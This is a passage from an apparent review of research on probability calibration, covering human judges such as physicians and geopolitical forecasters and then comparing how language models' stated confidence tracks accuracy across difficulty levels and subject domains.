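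Regular feedback is not always enough to make people well calibrated. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to others and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident. Perhaps players can be calibrated about single contracts, which come up many times in an evening, without being calibrated about whole sessions. They may also let hope affect their predictions about themselves.

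### Why physicians overestimate pneumonia

Physicians seem to meet two of Keren's conditions. They face the same question about one coughing patient after another, and they have plenty of practice. If Keren is right, inadequate feedback should explain their poor calibration.

Physicians get selective feedback. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, reports that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray for patients they considered more likely to have pneumonia, so they find out more about those patients than about the ones they send home. This selection explains persistent underestimates of risk better than overestimates. A physician who rarely X-rays patients judged to be low-risk won't notice missed cases among them, and so could go on underestimating their risk. But patients judged to be high-risk do get X-rays, and the physician should learn from a clear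 X-ray that the estimate was too high.

Selective feedback can explain overestimation only if something also makes false alarms look like correct diagnoses. Treatment could do this, because if a patient without pneumonia takes antibiotics and gets better, the recovery seems to confirm the diagnosis. This explanation is plausible, but these studies didn't test it.

A rival explanation is that physicians inflate the probability of pneumonia because missing a case is worse than treating a healthy patient. But that harm should affect whether they treat a patient, not how likely they think pneumonia is. If a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, a physician should treat anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 10%, but should still estimate a 20% chance as 20%.

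Most of the physicians seem to have understood this distinction. Christensen-Szalanski found that they acted as if a patient had the disease when its probability was above some threshold, and as if the patient didn't when it was below. This is rational when one kind of error is worse than the other. The thresholds varied greatly between physicians. Their use of thresholds is some evidence against the idea that they overstated probabilities because one error was worse, since a physician who has already allowed for that in the threshold has no reason to raise the probability too. But some may have done both. A direct test would be to ask physicians for the same probabilities when nothing depended on the answer, for example by using old records.

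Physicians may also overestimate disease for a simpler reason: they give too little weight to signs that a patient is healthy, whatever the feedback or the consequences of a mistake. *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, found that physicians misused normal findings in patients with a cough. The paper suggests that people have trouble processing the absence of a problem, and that patients themselves emphasise what is wrong.

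The contrast with weather forecasters is consistent with Keren's explanation but doesn't prove it, because forecasters not only get fuller feedback than physicians but also have a different job. They publish a probability and leave other people to decide whether to carry an umbrella, so they have less reason to let the consequences of an error influence the probability they give.

### Known unknowns

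Outside such occupations, people must judge how much they know without a record of past results. Walters and colleagues argue that people do this badly because they focus on the evidence they have and neglect what is missing. They use "known unknown" to mean a relevant fact that a person is aware of not knowing.

In one experiment, 134 students listed reasons for feeling more or less confident in their answers, then rated how much each reason concerned something unknown. Students who thought more about unknowns were less overconfident. This is only a correlation, and students who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention what they didn't know.

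The next experiment tested cause and effect by having participants answer eight questions with four options each, such as which of four cars has the largest engine. One group first wrote down two missing pieces of information that would help, for example "I don't know what a CX-5 is". Another group used an older technique, writing down two reasons why a rejected option might be right.

| | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
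|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| List missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| List reasons for another option | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Listing missing information lowered confidence. Listing reasons for another option didn't lower confidence but improved accuracy, probably because some people convinced themselves of the right answer.

The older technique comes from *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Participants wrote down reasons for and against both answers to two-option questions, and their overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points. In a follow-up experiment, writing a reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, but writing a reason for it made no difference, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway.

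The third experiment by Walters and colleagues, which covered nine subjects, is the most relevant to differences between fields. A general instruction to be less confident would help in some subjects and do harm in others. Listing missing information seemed to be more selective, cutting overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points in the subjects where people had been overconfident and moving the others only from −2.6 to −3.9. This suggests that people had signs of their own ignorance but weren't using them. However, the difference between the two effects fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), so the selectivity needs to be replicated.

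Walters and colleagues distinguish gaps people can recognise when prompted from gaps they would need more education to notice, so the technique should work worst for people who know least about a field. Someone who has never heard of uranium enrichment, for example, can't list a country's stock of enriched uranium as a missing fact when judging whether the country has nuclear weapons.

People may be poorly calibrated even when they notice gaps in their knowledge. Soll, Palley and colleagues asked people to assign probabilities to the possible values of uncertain quantities. The participants were aware of what they didn't know, but their distributions were still too narrow because they didn't know how to account for it.

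### Whether training carries over

If good calibration comes from feedback, it should be possible to teach. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions. After each session, participants saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy and discussed the results. Koriat and colleagues report that overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 points on sets of similar difficulty. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a three-session version produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

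The participants improved by seeing how often they were right at each level of confidence, without ever learning which individual answers were right. This suggests that a judge can benefit from a running tally without knowing the result of any single judgement, which refines Keren's condition. It also suggests that people learned something simple, such as to say 70% where they used to say 80%.

Such an adjustment should work only where the original bias is similar. Consistent with this, training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

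A follow-up shows more precisely what people had learned. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 new or long-forgotten questions to 15 people who had completed the training three months to a year earlier. They gave the same questions to 12 untrained people and eight experts on probability judgement, including themselves. The questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther away, or which of two events came first. The researchers measured difficulty by the ratio of the two numbers involved, without using anyone's answers. A question comparing two cities of almost equal population is harder than one comparing a village with a capital.

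The untrained group was 5.7 points overconfident. The trained group was slightly underconfident, and its calibration was better than that of either other group. The experts had overcorrected and were 6.8 points underconfident. To see whether people adjusted to difficulty, the researchers divided the change in average confidence f by the change in accuracy d:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{f_{\text{easy}} - f_{\text{hard}}}{d_{\text{easy}} - d_{\text{hard}}}$$

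A perfectly calibrated judge would score about 1. The experts averaged 0.60, the untrained people 0.37 and the trained people 0.30. Across all three groups, accuracy was about 24 points higher on the easy questions, so the trained people's score of 0.30 means their confidence was only about 7 points higher on those questions. Training had lowered people's confidence overall without making them better at telling when to be confident.

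The trained group got 67% right both in its last round of training and on the new test. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that its good calibration may have depended on that coincidence, and that the same people would probably look underconfident on an easier test.

Learning more about a subject doesn't by itself make people better calibrated. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) gave some participants feedback on their judgements about art history and gave others information about art. The feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination, while the information improved discrimination but increased overconfidence. Stone and Opel also doubt that the handwriting training improved people's calibration skill. It made the task easier, so the hard–easy effect alone could explain their better calibration.

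### A forecasting tournament

Volunteers forecasting world politics were fairly well calibrated on average in a study by Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. The experiments above would suggest poor calibration in this field, because its questions have little in common and answers take months to arrive. The study analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers in a three-year tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 344 questions ranged from the next pope to North Korean nuclear tests, and the agency had avoided easy ones. The forecasters were 65.4% confident on average and right 63.3% of the time. They were therefore overconfident by about 2 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives 3%.

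Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training warned against overconfidence, gave practice with feedback, and encouraged forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened before.

| Overconfidence, in points | No training | One hour of training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 | 2.0 |
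| Working in a team | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The benefit of training lasted through the year and applied to far more varied questions than the laboratory training had covered. But forecasters with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. People who considered themselves experts on a question weren't noticeably better calibrated about it either.

The tournament weakens the claim that calibration requires closely related judgements and prompt feedback, since questions stayed open for 114 days on average. But the forecasters had other advantages. They had to divide 100% among all possible outcomes, they saw their Brier scores regularly, and they could revise a forecast whenever news arrived. They were also unusually committed, and most spent several hours a week on the task. Because everyone had these advantages, the study can't show which mattered.

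Even these forecasters were unreliable when they felt certain. They assigned a probability of 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and only 84% of those came true. The untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up did about the same, with 85% of their certain answers correct.

### Conditions to check in any judge

No single condition in these studies guarantees good calibration, and the tournament shows that people can do well without all of them. They can still serve as a set of checks on any judge in a given field, including a language model:

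1. Does the same bias recur across the field? Split the field's questions at random and see whether overconfidence on one half predicts overconfidence on the other. If it does, feedback on past questions should help with new ones.
2. Does the judge get feedback on a fair sample of its judgements? Compare the share of outcomes that come back at each level of confidence, and how long they take. Feedback on only the high-probability cases leaves errors elsewhere uncorrected.
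3. Has the judge seen its own accuracy at each level of confidence, in this field and at this difficulty? General experience and subject knowledge are poor substitutes.
4. Does confidence change enough between easy and hard questions? Define difficulty without using the judge's answers and calculate the sensitivity ratio. A judge with no overall bias and a ratio of 0.3 will be miscalibrated as soon as the difficulty changes.
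5. Does the stated probability stay the same when the cost of an error changes? If it rises with the cost of missing a case, it is partly a decision.
6. Does confidence fall when the judge has to list what it doesn't know? If it falls mainly in fields where the judge was overconfident, the judge could recognise its gaps but was ignoring them. If overconfidence persists, the judge may be unable to recognise the gaps, or may not know how much to allow for them.

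## Whether language models show the hard–easy effect

The simplest explanation for uneven calibration in language models is that they show the same hard–easy effect as people. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's confidence falls less than its accuracy as questions get harder.
2. Obscure and recent topics are harder for the model, because its training text contains little or nothing about them.
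3. So the model is more overconfident on obscure and recent topics.

Hardly anyone would dispute that these topics are harder, so the argument depends mainly on how confidence responds to difficulty. Suppose average confidence f on a topic rises in a straight line with accuracy d, so that f = a + bd. Overconfidence is then

$$f - d = a - (1-b)\,d$$

Here b is the sensitivity ratio from the human studies. If b is 1, confidence changes as much as accuracy does, so overconfidence stays constant. If b is 0, confidence doesn't change, and each point of lost accuracy adds a point of overconfidence.

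The topic enters this equation only through accuracy, so if difficulty alone explains overconfidence, a model should be equally overconfident on any two topics where it is equally accurate. Suppose a model gets 60% right on both jazz and medieval law, but is 10 points overconfident about jazz and 25 points overconfident about law. Something besides difficulty must then explain the gap, such as misleading text about medieval law or a test maker who favors trick questions. Difficulty alone does not explain people's overconfidence. In the review of 130 question sets, people were twice as overconfident on selected sets as on representative sets of the same accuracy.

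### Eleven models and six question sets

Michael and colleagues ran a preregistered study of 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Five were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six, which the study classes as chat models, were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The headline result, 88% confidence against 79% accuracy, hides large differences between the six question sets. Averaged over the 11 models, the results were:

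| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |

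Weighting the six sets equally gives about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. The headline averages therefore depend on the weighting, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is similar either way.

Models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, which looks like the human pattern. But there are only six sets, and they differ in much more than difficulty. HaluEval doesn't really belong in the comparison, because the models judged answers supplied by the researchers, about half of them false by design, instead of answering the questions themselves. The 52.1% is therefore the share of true answers in the set, and the 69% confidence means that the models overestimated how likely the supplied answers were to be true.

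All 11 models attempted the same 86 logic puzzles. Four got 95% to 97% right and the other seven got 29% to 45%, so the average accuracy doesn't describe any of them. The four successful models were 94% confident on average and the other seven 78%, a difference of only 16 points, although their accuracy differed by 59 points.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. It uses US life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. A typical question is how old an American man will be when he dies, given that he has lived at least 25 years. The model gives an age and its confidence that the true age is within a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of that answer. LifeEval has 808 combinations of sex, age reached and margin.

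The life tables give the exact probability that a guess is right. For a guess of k years with radius r, about a person of sex s who has reached age a, it is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

where S_i is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age.

With a radius of one year, the models gave 34.2% confidence on average and the true probability was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, they gave 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while accuracy rose by 82, a sensitivity ratio of 0.56. A straight line through these two results would put the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%. On Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's test, the ratio was 0.37 for untrained people and 0.60 for experts. The comparison favors the models, because a question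 that asks for an age "within 1 year" is obviously harder than one that allows 20, whereas people comparing two cities couldn't see how close the populations were.

Michael and colleagues also calculated a difficulty coefficient for each model, which measures how fast its overconfidence rises with question difficulty. They defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the highest probability of being correct that any guess could achieve. If a model always makes the best guess and always gives 60% confidence, each extra point of difficulty lowers its accuracy by one point and raises its overconfidence by the same amount, so the coefficient is 1. If confidence falls exactly as fast as accuracy, the coefficient is 0. For a model that guesses well, the coefficient is roughly 1 − b.

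| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Difficulty coefficient | Answers with strong signs of memorised tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 | 0.3% |
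| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.94 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 | 0.0% |

The average coefficient was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Almost all the models guessed with about the same accuracy, so they differed mainly in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3's confidence did not vary with difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an outlier among the chat models, whose average would be 0.84 without it, and it solved the logic puzzles as well as the best reasoning models did.

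Some of the gap may come from memory, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check each response for signs that the model was recalling specific values from the tables. The three models with the most signs of recall were all reasoning models. When the researchers kept only responses with no sign of recall, the averages barely changed, at 0.20 and 0.73. But that left at most 45 responses each for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and o3's coefficient rose to 0.41. The two Claude Sonnet models are better evidence that memorised tables can't explain the whole advantage of the reasoning models. They showed almost no strong signs of recall, hundreds of their responses remained, and their coefficients were still 0.18 and 0.26.

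### Checking for artefacts

LifeEval avoids a problem that Merkle identified in human studies, where good luck on a short test both raises accuracy and lowers overconfidence. Its accuracy is an exact probability, and its difficulty comes from the life tables instead of the model's own answers. The questions were also not chosen for being tricky. A perfectly calibrated model would have a coefficient of zero.

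The scale-end effect remains a possible cause, since reported confidence cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the true probability is 9.6% and reports are equally likely to err by 20 points in either direction, the low reports stop at 0% and the average is 14.8%, about 5 points too high. An average of 34.2%, as observed, would require errors of about 59 points in each direction. Random error near the ends of the scale can therefore explain some of the hard–easy effect, but probably not most of it.

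Michael and colleagues attribute the hard–easy effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. This explanation fits LifeEval less well than trivia, because the radius is written in the question and ten of the 11 models ran at a setting that removes most randomness from their output. Errors in the middle of the scale should also cancel out over hundreds of questions. It seems more likely that the weaker models habitually give the same few confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found this pattern in the models it tested, along with overconfidence at the value each model used most. At that value, GPT-5.2's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 6, 10 and 14 points on three kinds of task.

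LifeEval is therefore good evidence that many models adjust their confidence too little for difficulty, even when the difficulty is obvious. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning models can recognise difficulty on other tasks. Someone who knows the life tables can calculate the chance that a guess is within five years, but no such table exists for the chance that a memory of an obscure singer is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a coefficient of only 0.09 on LifeEval, but on the true-or-false trivia it was 99% confident and 85% accurate.

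### Comparing topics at equal accuracy

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert levels. They concluded that the models were less sensitive to difficulty than the people in Moore and Healy's experiments, although those people had answered different questions.

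When an ordinary prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, the models reported nearly the same confidence on hard and easy questions. Claude 3 Sonnet got 29% of the expert physics questions and 90% of the high-school biology questions right, but its calibration errors imply that its average confidence was about 85% on the physics and 90% on the biology.

These results include several pairs of subjects with almost equal accuracy:

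| Model | Subject | Accuracy | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | College physics | 53.0% | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Expert biology | 54.3% | 29.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | College physics | 52.0% | 37.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | College chemistry | 54.0% | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | College physics | 67.0% | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o | Expert biology | 68.6% | 20.1 |

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but errors this large at this accuracy must be mostly overconfidence. The errors within each pair are close, as the argument from difficulty predicts. They differ by up to 5 points, which could easily be chance, since each subject had at most about 100 questions.

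However, a model that gives nearly the same confidence to everything is bound to pass this test. Its overconfidence is a constant minus its accuracy, so equal accuracy guarantees equal overconfidence. The test is more revealing for models whose confidence varies. Four models in the study by Michael and colleagues got at least 94% right on both the logic puzzles and the reading questions:

| Model | Logic: right / confidence | Reading: right / confidence | Extra overconfidence on logic, in points |
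|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% / 100% | 94% / 87% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 99% / 89% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 98% | 99% / 93% | 8 |
| o3 | 97% / 82% | 98% / 76% | 7 |

All four fail the test. The standard error of each difference is only 2 or 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. Perhaps a model can check its answer to a logic puzzle against the rules, but has to choose the best of several defensible answers to a reading question, and so is less confident even when it nearly always chooses correctly. Whatever the cause, the kind of task affected confidence separately from difficulty. However, accuracy was near perfect in all these comparisons, and it is at the low end of the range on a model's obscure and recent topics.

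### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with a model's judgment of how likely it is to be right. They proposed answer-free confidence estimation, in which they show the model ten questions and ask how many it could answer correctly, without having it answer them. They ask for the answers in a separate prompt.

A third method separates the effect of answering from the effect of estimating a score out of ten. In this quiz-like version, the model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. Averaging ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level gives:

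| Average ECE, in points | Confidence with each answer | Score estimated after answering | Score estimated without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The paper reports a 58.4% reduction in average ECE for GPT-4o, but its results by subject show that this figure is for Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o's reduction was about 43%. For Llama and Claude, nearly all the improvement came from not having the models answer first. For GPT-4o, about half came from having it estimate a total score.

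A model's error can fall without the model getting better at recognising hard questions. GPT-4o's confidence became more sensitive to difficulty, but confidence in Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet still varied fairly little with difficulty and was just lower overall. The drop reduced error on hard questions but increased it on easy ones. On college biology, where both models got about 90% right, their ECE rose from under 5 points to 17. The same shift appears in a newer model, Llama 3.2 90B, whose confidence fell from 92% to 80% on high-school physics and from 83% to 74% on expert physics, so the gap between the two levels shrank slightly. Calibration training had much the same effect on people.

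GPT-4o gave a more encouraging result on two sets of 100 open-ended questions. With ordinary prompting, it was 77% confident on Natural Questions, where it got 74% right, and 87% confident on SimpleQA, where it got 31% right. Its confidence was higher on the much harder set. When it estimated its score without answering, it predicted 75% and 25%, and the actual scores were 74% and 36%. (The paper gives an ECE of 6 points for the SimpleQA estimate, which can't be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap of 11 points.)

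One possible reason for the improvement is that a model is more confident in answers it has already given. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured it. This extra confidence can't arise before the model has answered, which would explain why confidence falls across the board, but not why GPT-4o became more sensitive to difficulty.

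### Results on newer models

The advantage of asking for a model's confidence before it answers doesn't seem to hold in newer models. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering single questions.

| ECE | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
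| Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

On trivia, the order made no difference. On mathematics and logic, confidence was better calibrated after the answer, except for Claude on logic. A second study, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), added five open models and used nine datasets. Confidence was again generally better calibrated after answering, by modest margins. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65% of a sample. This excluded very easy sets, where estimates made without answering do worst, so easy questions alone don't explain the result. But Kale asked about one question at a time, while Xu and colleagues asked for a score out of ten. This difference in method may matter as much as the age of the models.

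*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before answering, which estimates the chance of solving a question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether a particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, its confidence beforehand should be 60%. Afterwards, it could ideally give 100% to the successful attempts and 0% to the failures. Both estimates are perfectly calibrated, but only the later one identifies the errors. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence predictor for the model Qwen3-8B and found that calibration and discrimination were better after the answer than before it. The earlier estimate took at most 44 milliseconds, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds for the later one, so it may still be useful when a system must decide whether to search the web before answering.

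Newer models remain overconfident about tasks they haven't attempted. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks, with extended reasoning switched off. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

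In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. They gave each model up to nine tasks in a row and told it the result of each one it attempted. Even at the end, every model's average predicted chance of success was above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident with experience, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Models therefore differ in overconfidence even when researchers match difficulty to each model's ability.

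In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) had 38 models rate the difficulty of 60 graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models could pick out very hard problems but couldn't reliably rank the rest. Accuracy was 67% on the quarter of problems rated easiest, 68% on the next quarter, 59% on the third and 38% on the quarter rated hardest. The correlation between ratings and accuracy was only −0.185.

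Akimitsu also made the problems harder by adding an irrelevant passage, which lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. The models rated these versions 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale. That difference isn't statistically significant, so the paper's title overstates the result, especially since the models were rating difficulty, not confidence. But if the models were sensitive to difficulty, their ratings should have risen to match the drop in accuracy, and they didn't.

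### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

Some researchers liken overconfidence in language models to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the least competent people overestimate themselves most. *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023) made an early comparison, citing wrong answers that GPT-4 gave with high confidence. The Dunning–Kruger effect is closely related to the hard–easy effect. Dunning–Kruger studies compare weak and strong judges on the same questions, while hard–easy studies compare the same judge on hard and easy questions. Both kinds of study plot overconfidence against accuracy, so they are open to the same statistical objections.

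The evidence for the pattern in models is poor. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) tested four models and found that the least accurate, Kimi K2, was 96% confident but 23% right. But Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%, which suggests the researchers' software misread its answers. Two of the standard deviations reported for confidence are also impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. Without Kimi K2 the pattern disappears, because the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was worse calibrated than the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5.

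*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) bears more directly on obscure topics. It tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and reports more overconfidence in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python and JavaScript. But its main correlations use a different measure of overestimation, the model's stated confidence minus a score based on which of two questions it was more confident about. By that measure, overestimation rises with performance, the opposite of the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The paper also reports identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and the six models, although six models are too few to produce p-values that small.

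The study acknowledges that the pattern may be purely statistical. Even if models are more overconfident in rare languages, they are also less accurate in them, so either rarity or difficulty could explain the overconfidence. Separating the two would require comparing rare and common languages in which the same model is equally accurate.

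## How model confidence differs between subject domains

Researchers use the word "domain" in several senses. Usually it means a school subject, such as law or chemistry. It can also mean a kind of task, such as recalling a fact, doing a calculation or making a judgment. In other cases it means a topic that the training text covers well or barely at all, or a single programming language, as in a comparison of COBOL with Python.

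These divisions overlap. Questions on a law exam may require recall (the year of a ruling), calculation (the tax due on an inheritance) or judgment (whether a driver was negligent). The ruling may come from the US Supreme Court, which countless documents discuss, or from a district court that almost nobody writes about. A model that seems overconfident about law may be overconfident only about obscure courts, in which case it would probably be just as overconfident about obscure topics in other subjects, such as little-known rivers.

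The likely explanation for a difference in confidence depends on how the questions are grouped. A difference between law and chemistry may come from the people who wrote the two exams. A difference between recall and calculation points to how models produce answers, and one between well-covered and barely covered topics points to what they learned in training.

The kind of task affects accuracy. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 very hard questions, half of which test reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. For these models, a subject will look harder if its exam mostly tests recall.

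### Six groups of exam subjects

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, compared subjects across 33 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Cacioli sorted 56 of the subjects into six groups, leaving out college medicine, which could have gone under either natural science or applied subjects. He drew 250 questions from each group and prompted the models for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100.

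The study measures discrimination, with these results:

| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models for which it ranked first | Models for which it ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

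After correction for the number of comparisons, applied subjects, such as law, medicine and accounting, scored significantly higher than every group except factual recall, and no other difference between groups was significant. Scores depended more on the model than on the subject. With all subjects combined, AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

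Difficulty doesn't explain this order. AUROC tends to fall as a task gets harder, but the applied questions had the highest AUROC and the lowest accuracy, averaging 82.8%. Humanities had the highest accuracy, at 92.2%, but only a middling AUROC. When Cacioli subtracted each model's averages to compare the groups within models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.01.

Cacioli suggests that applied questions depend on specific facts, so a model either retrieves the answer or has some sign that it can't, while a formal problem can lead through plausible steps to a wrong answer. This is only a hypothesis. Factual recall should fit it best, but its lead over formal reasoning could be due to chance.

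### The same models on other questions

The order also seems to depend on which questions stand for a subject. Kale, whose comparison of confidence before and after answering came up earlier, tested two of the same models on trivia and on mathematics problems from an online forum. The models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from four. The AUROCs, with Kale's taken after the answer, were:

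| | Factual recall (Cacioli) | Formal reasoning (Cacioli) | Trivia (Kale) | Mathematics (Kale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.778 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 0.751 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.703 | 0.791 |

On MMLU, GPT-5.4's confidence was far more informative about facts than about formal problems, but the reverse was true on Kale's questions. Working through a problem in writing may help a model judge its answer. It seems to have helped Claude, whose AUROC on mathematics was 0.500, no better than chance, before it attempted the problems. However, Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from unfinished solutions, which are easy to recognise as wrong. GPT-5.4 already had an AUROC of 0.719 before attempting the problems, so the questions themselves are a more likely cause for that model. The forum problems may vary more in difficulty, which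 would make the ones it can't solve easier to identify.

Kale also looked at whether confidence depends on the kind of mistake. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers into gaps in knowledge, invented facts and faulty reasoning. Confidence was highest for invented facts, averaging 84% before the answer and 76% afterwards, and lowest for faulty reasoning. The definitions partly account for this result, because an answer counted as an invented fact if the model stated it confidently and as a gap in knowledge if the model hedged. This weakens the evidence that errors of recall come with less warning than errors of calculation.

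### How far to trust the subject groups

The Atlas can't show where models are overconfident, because AUROC doesn't measure the level of confidence. Its subject-group results for single models are also unreliable. When Cacioli split the questions randomly into two halves, a model's overall AUROC on one half strongly predicted its AUROC on the other (r = 0.87), but its pattern across the six groups was barely consistent between halves (median r = 0.16). Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap between applied subjects (0.889) and natural science (0.485, no better than chance) may be exaggerated, because the model has the widest spread of the 33 and its run covered only 981 questions.

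When one model, GLM-5, was retested on the same 598 questions three months after its first run, its six groups came out in a similar order (ρ = 0.77, p = 0.07). If one model's pattern repeats on the same questions but most patterns don't carry over to new ones, the patterns probably reflect the particular questions more than the subjects.

Small numbers of errors also make the AUROC results less reliable. The median model made only 20 errors in a group, so each wrong answer accounts for a twentieth of the comparisons behind the AUROC, and one misleading question can move the result by up to 0.05. That is about half the gap between applied subjects and formal reasoning. All 33 models answered questions from the same pool, so a question that misleads one may mislead many, and averaging over models won't remove the effect.

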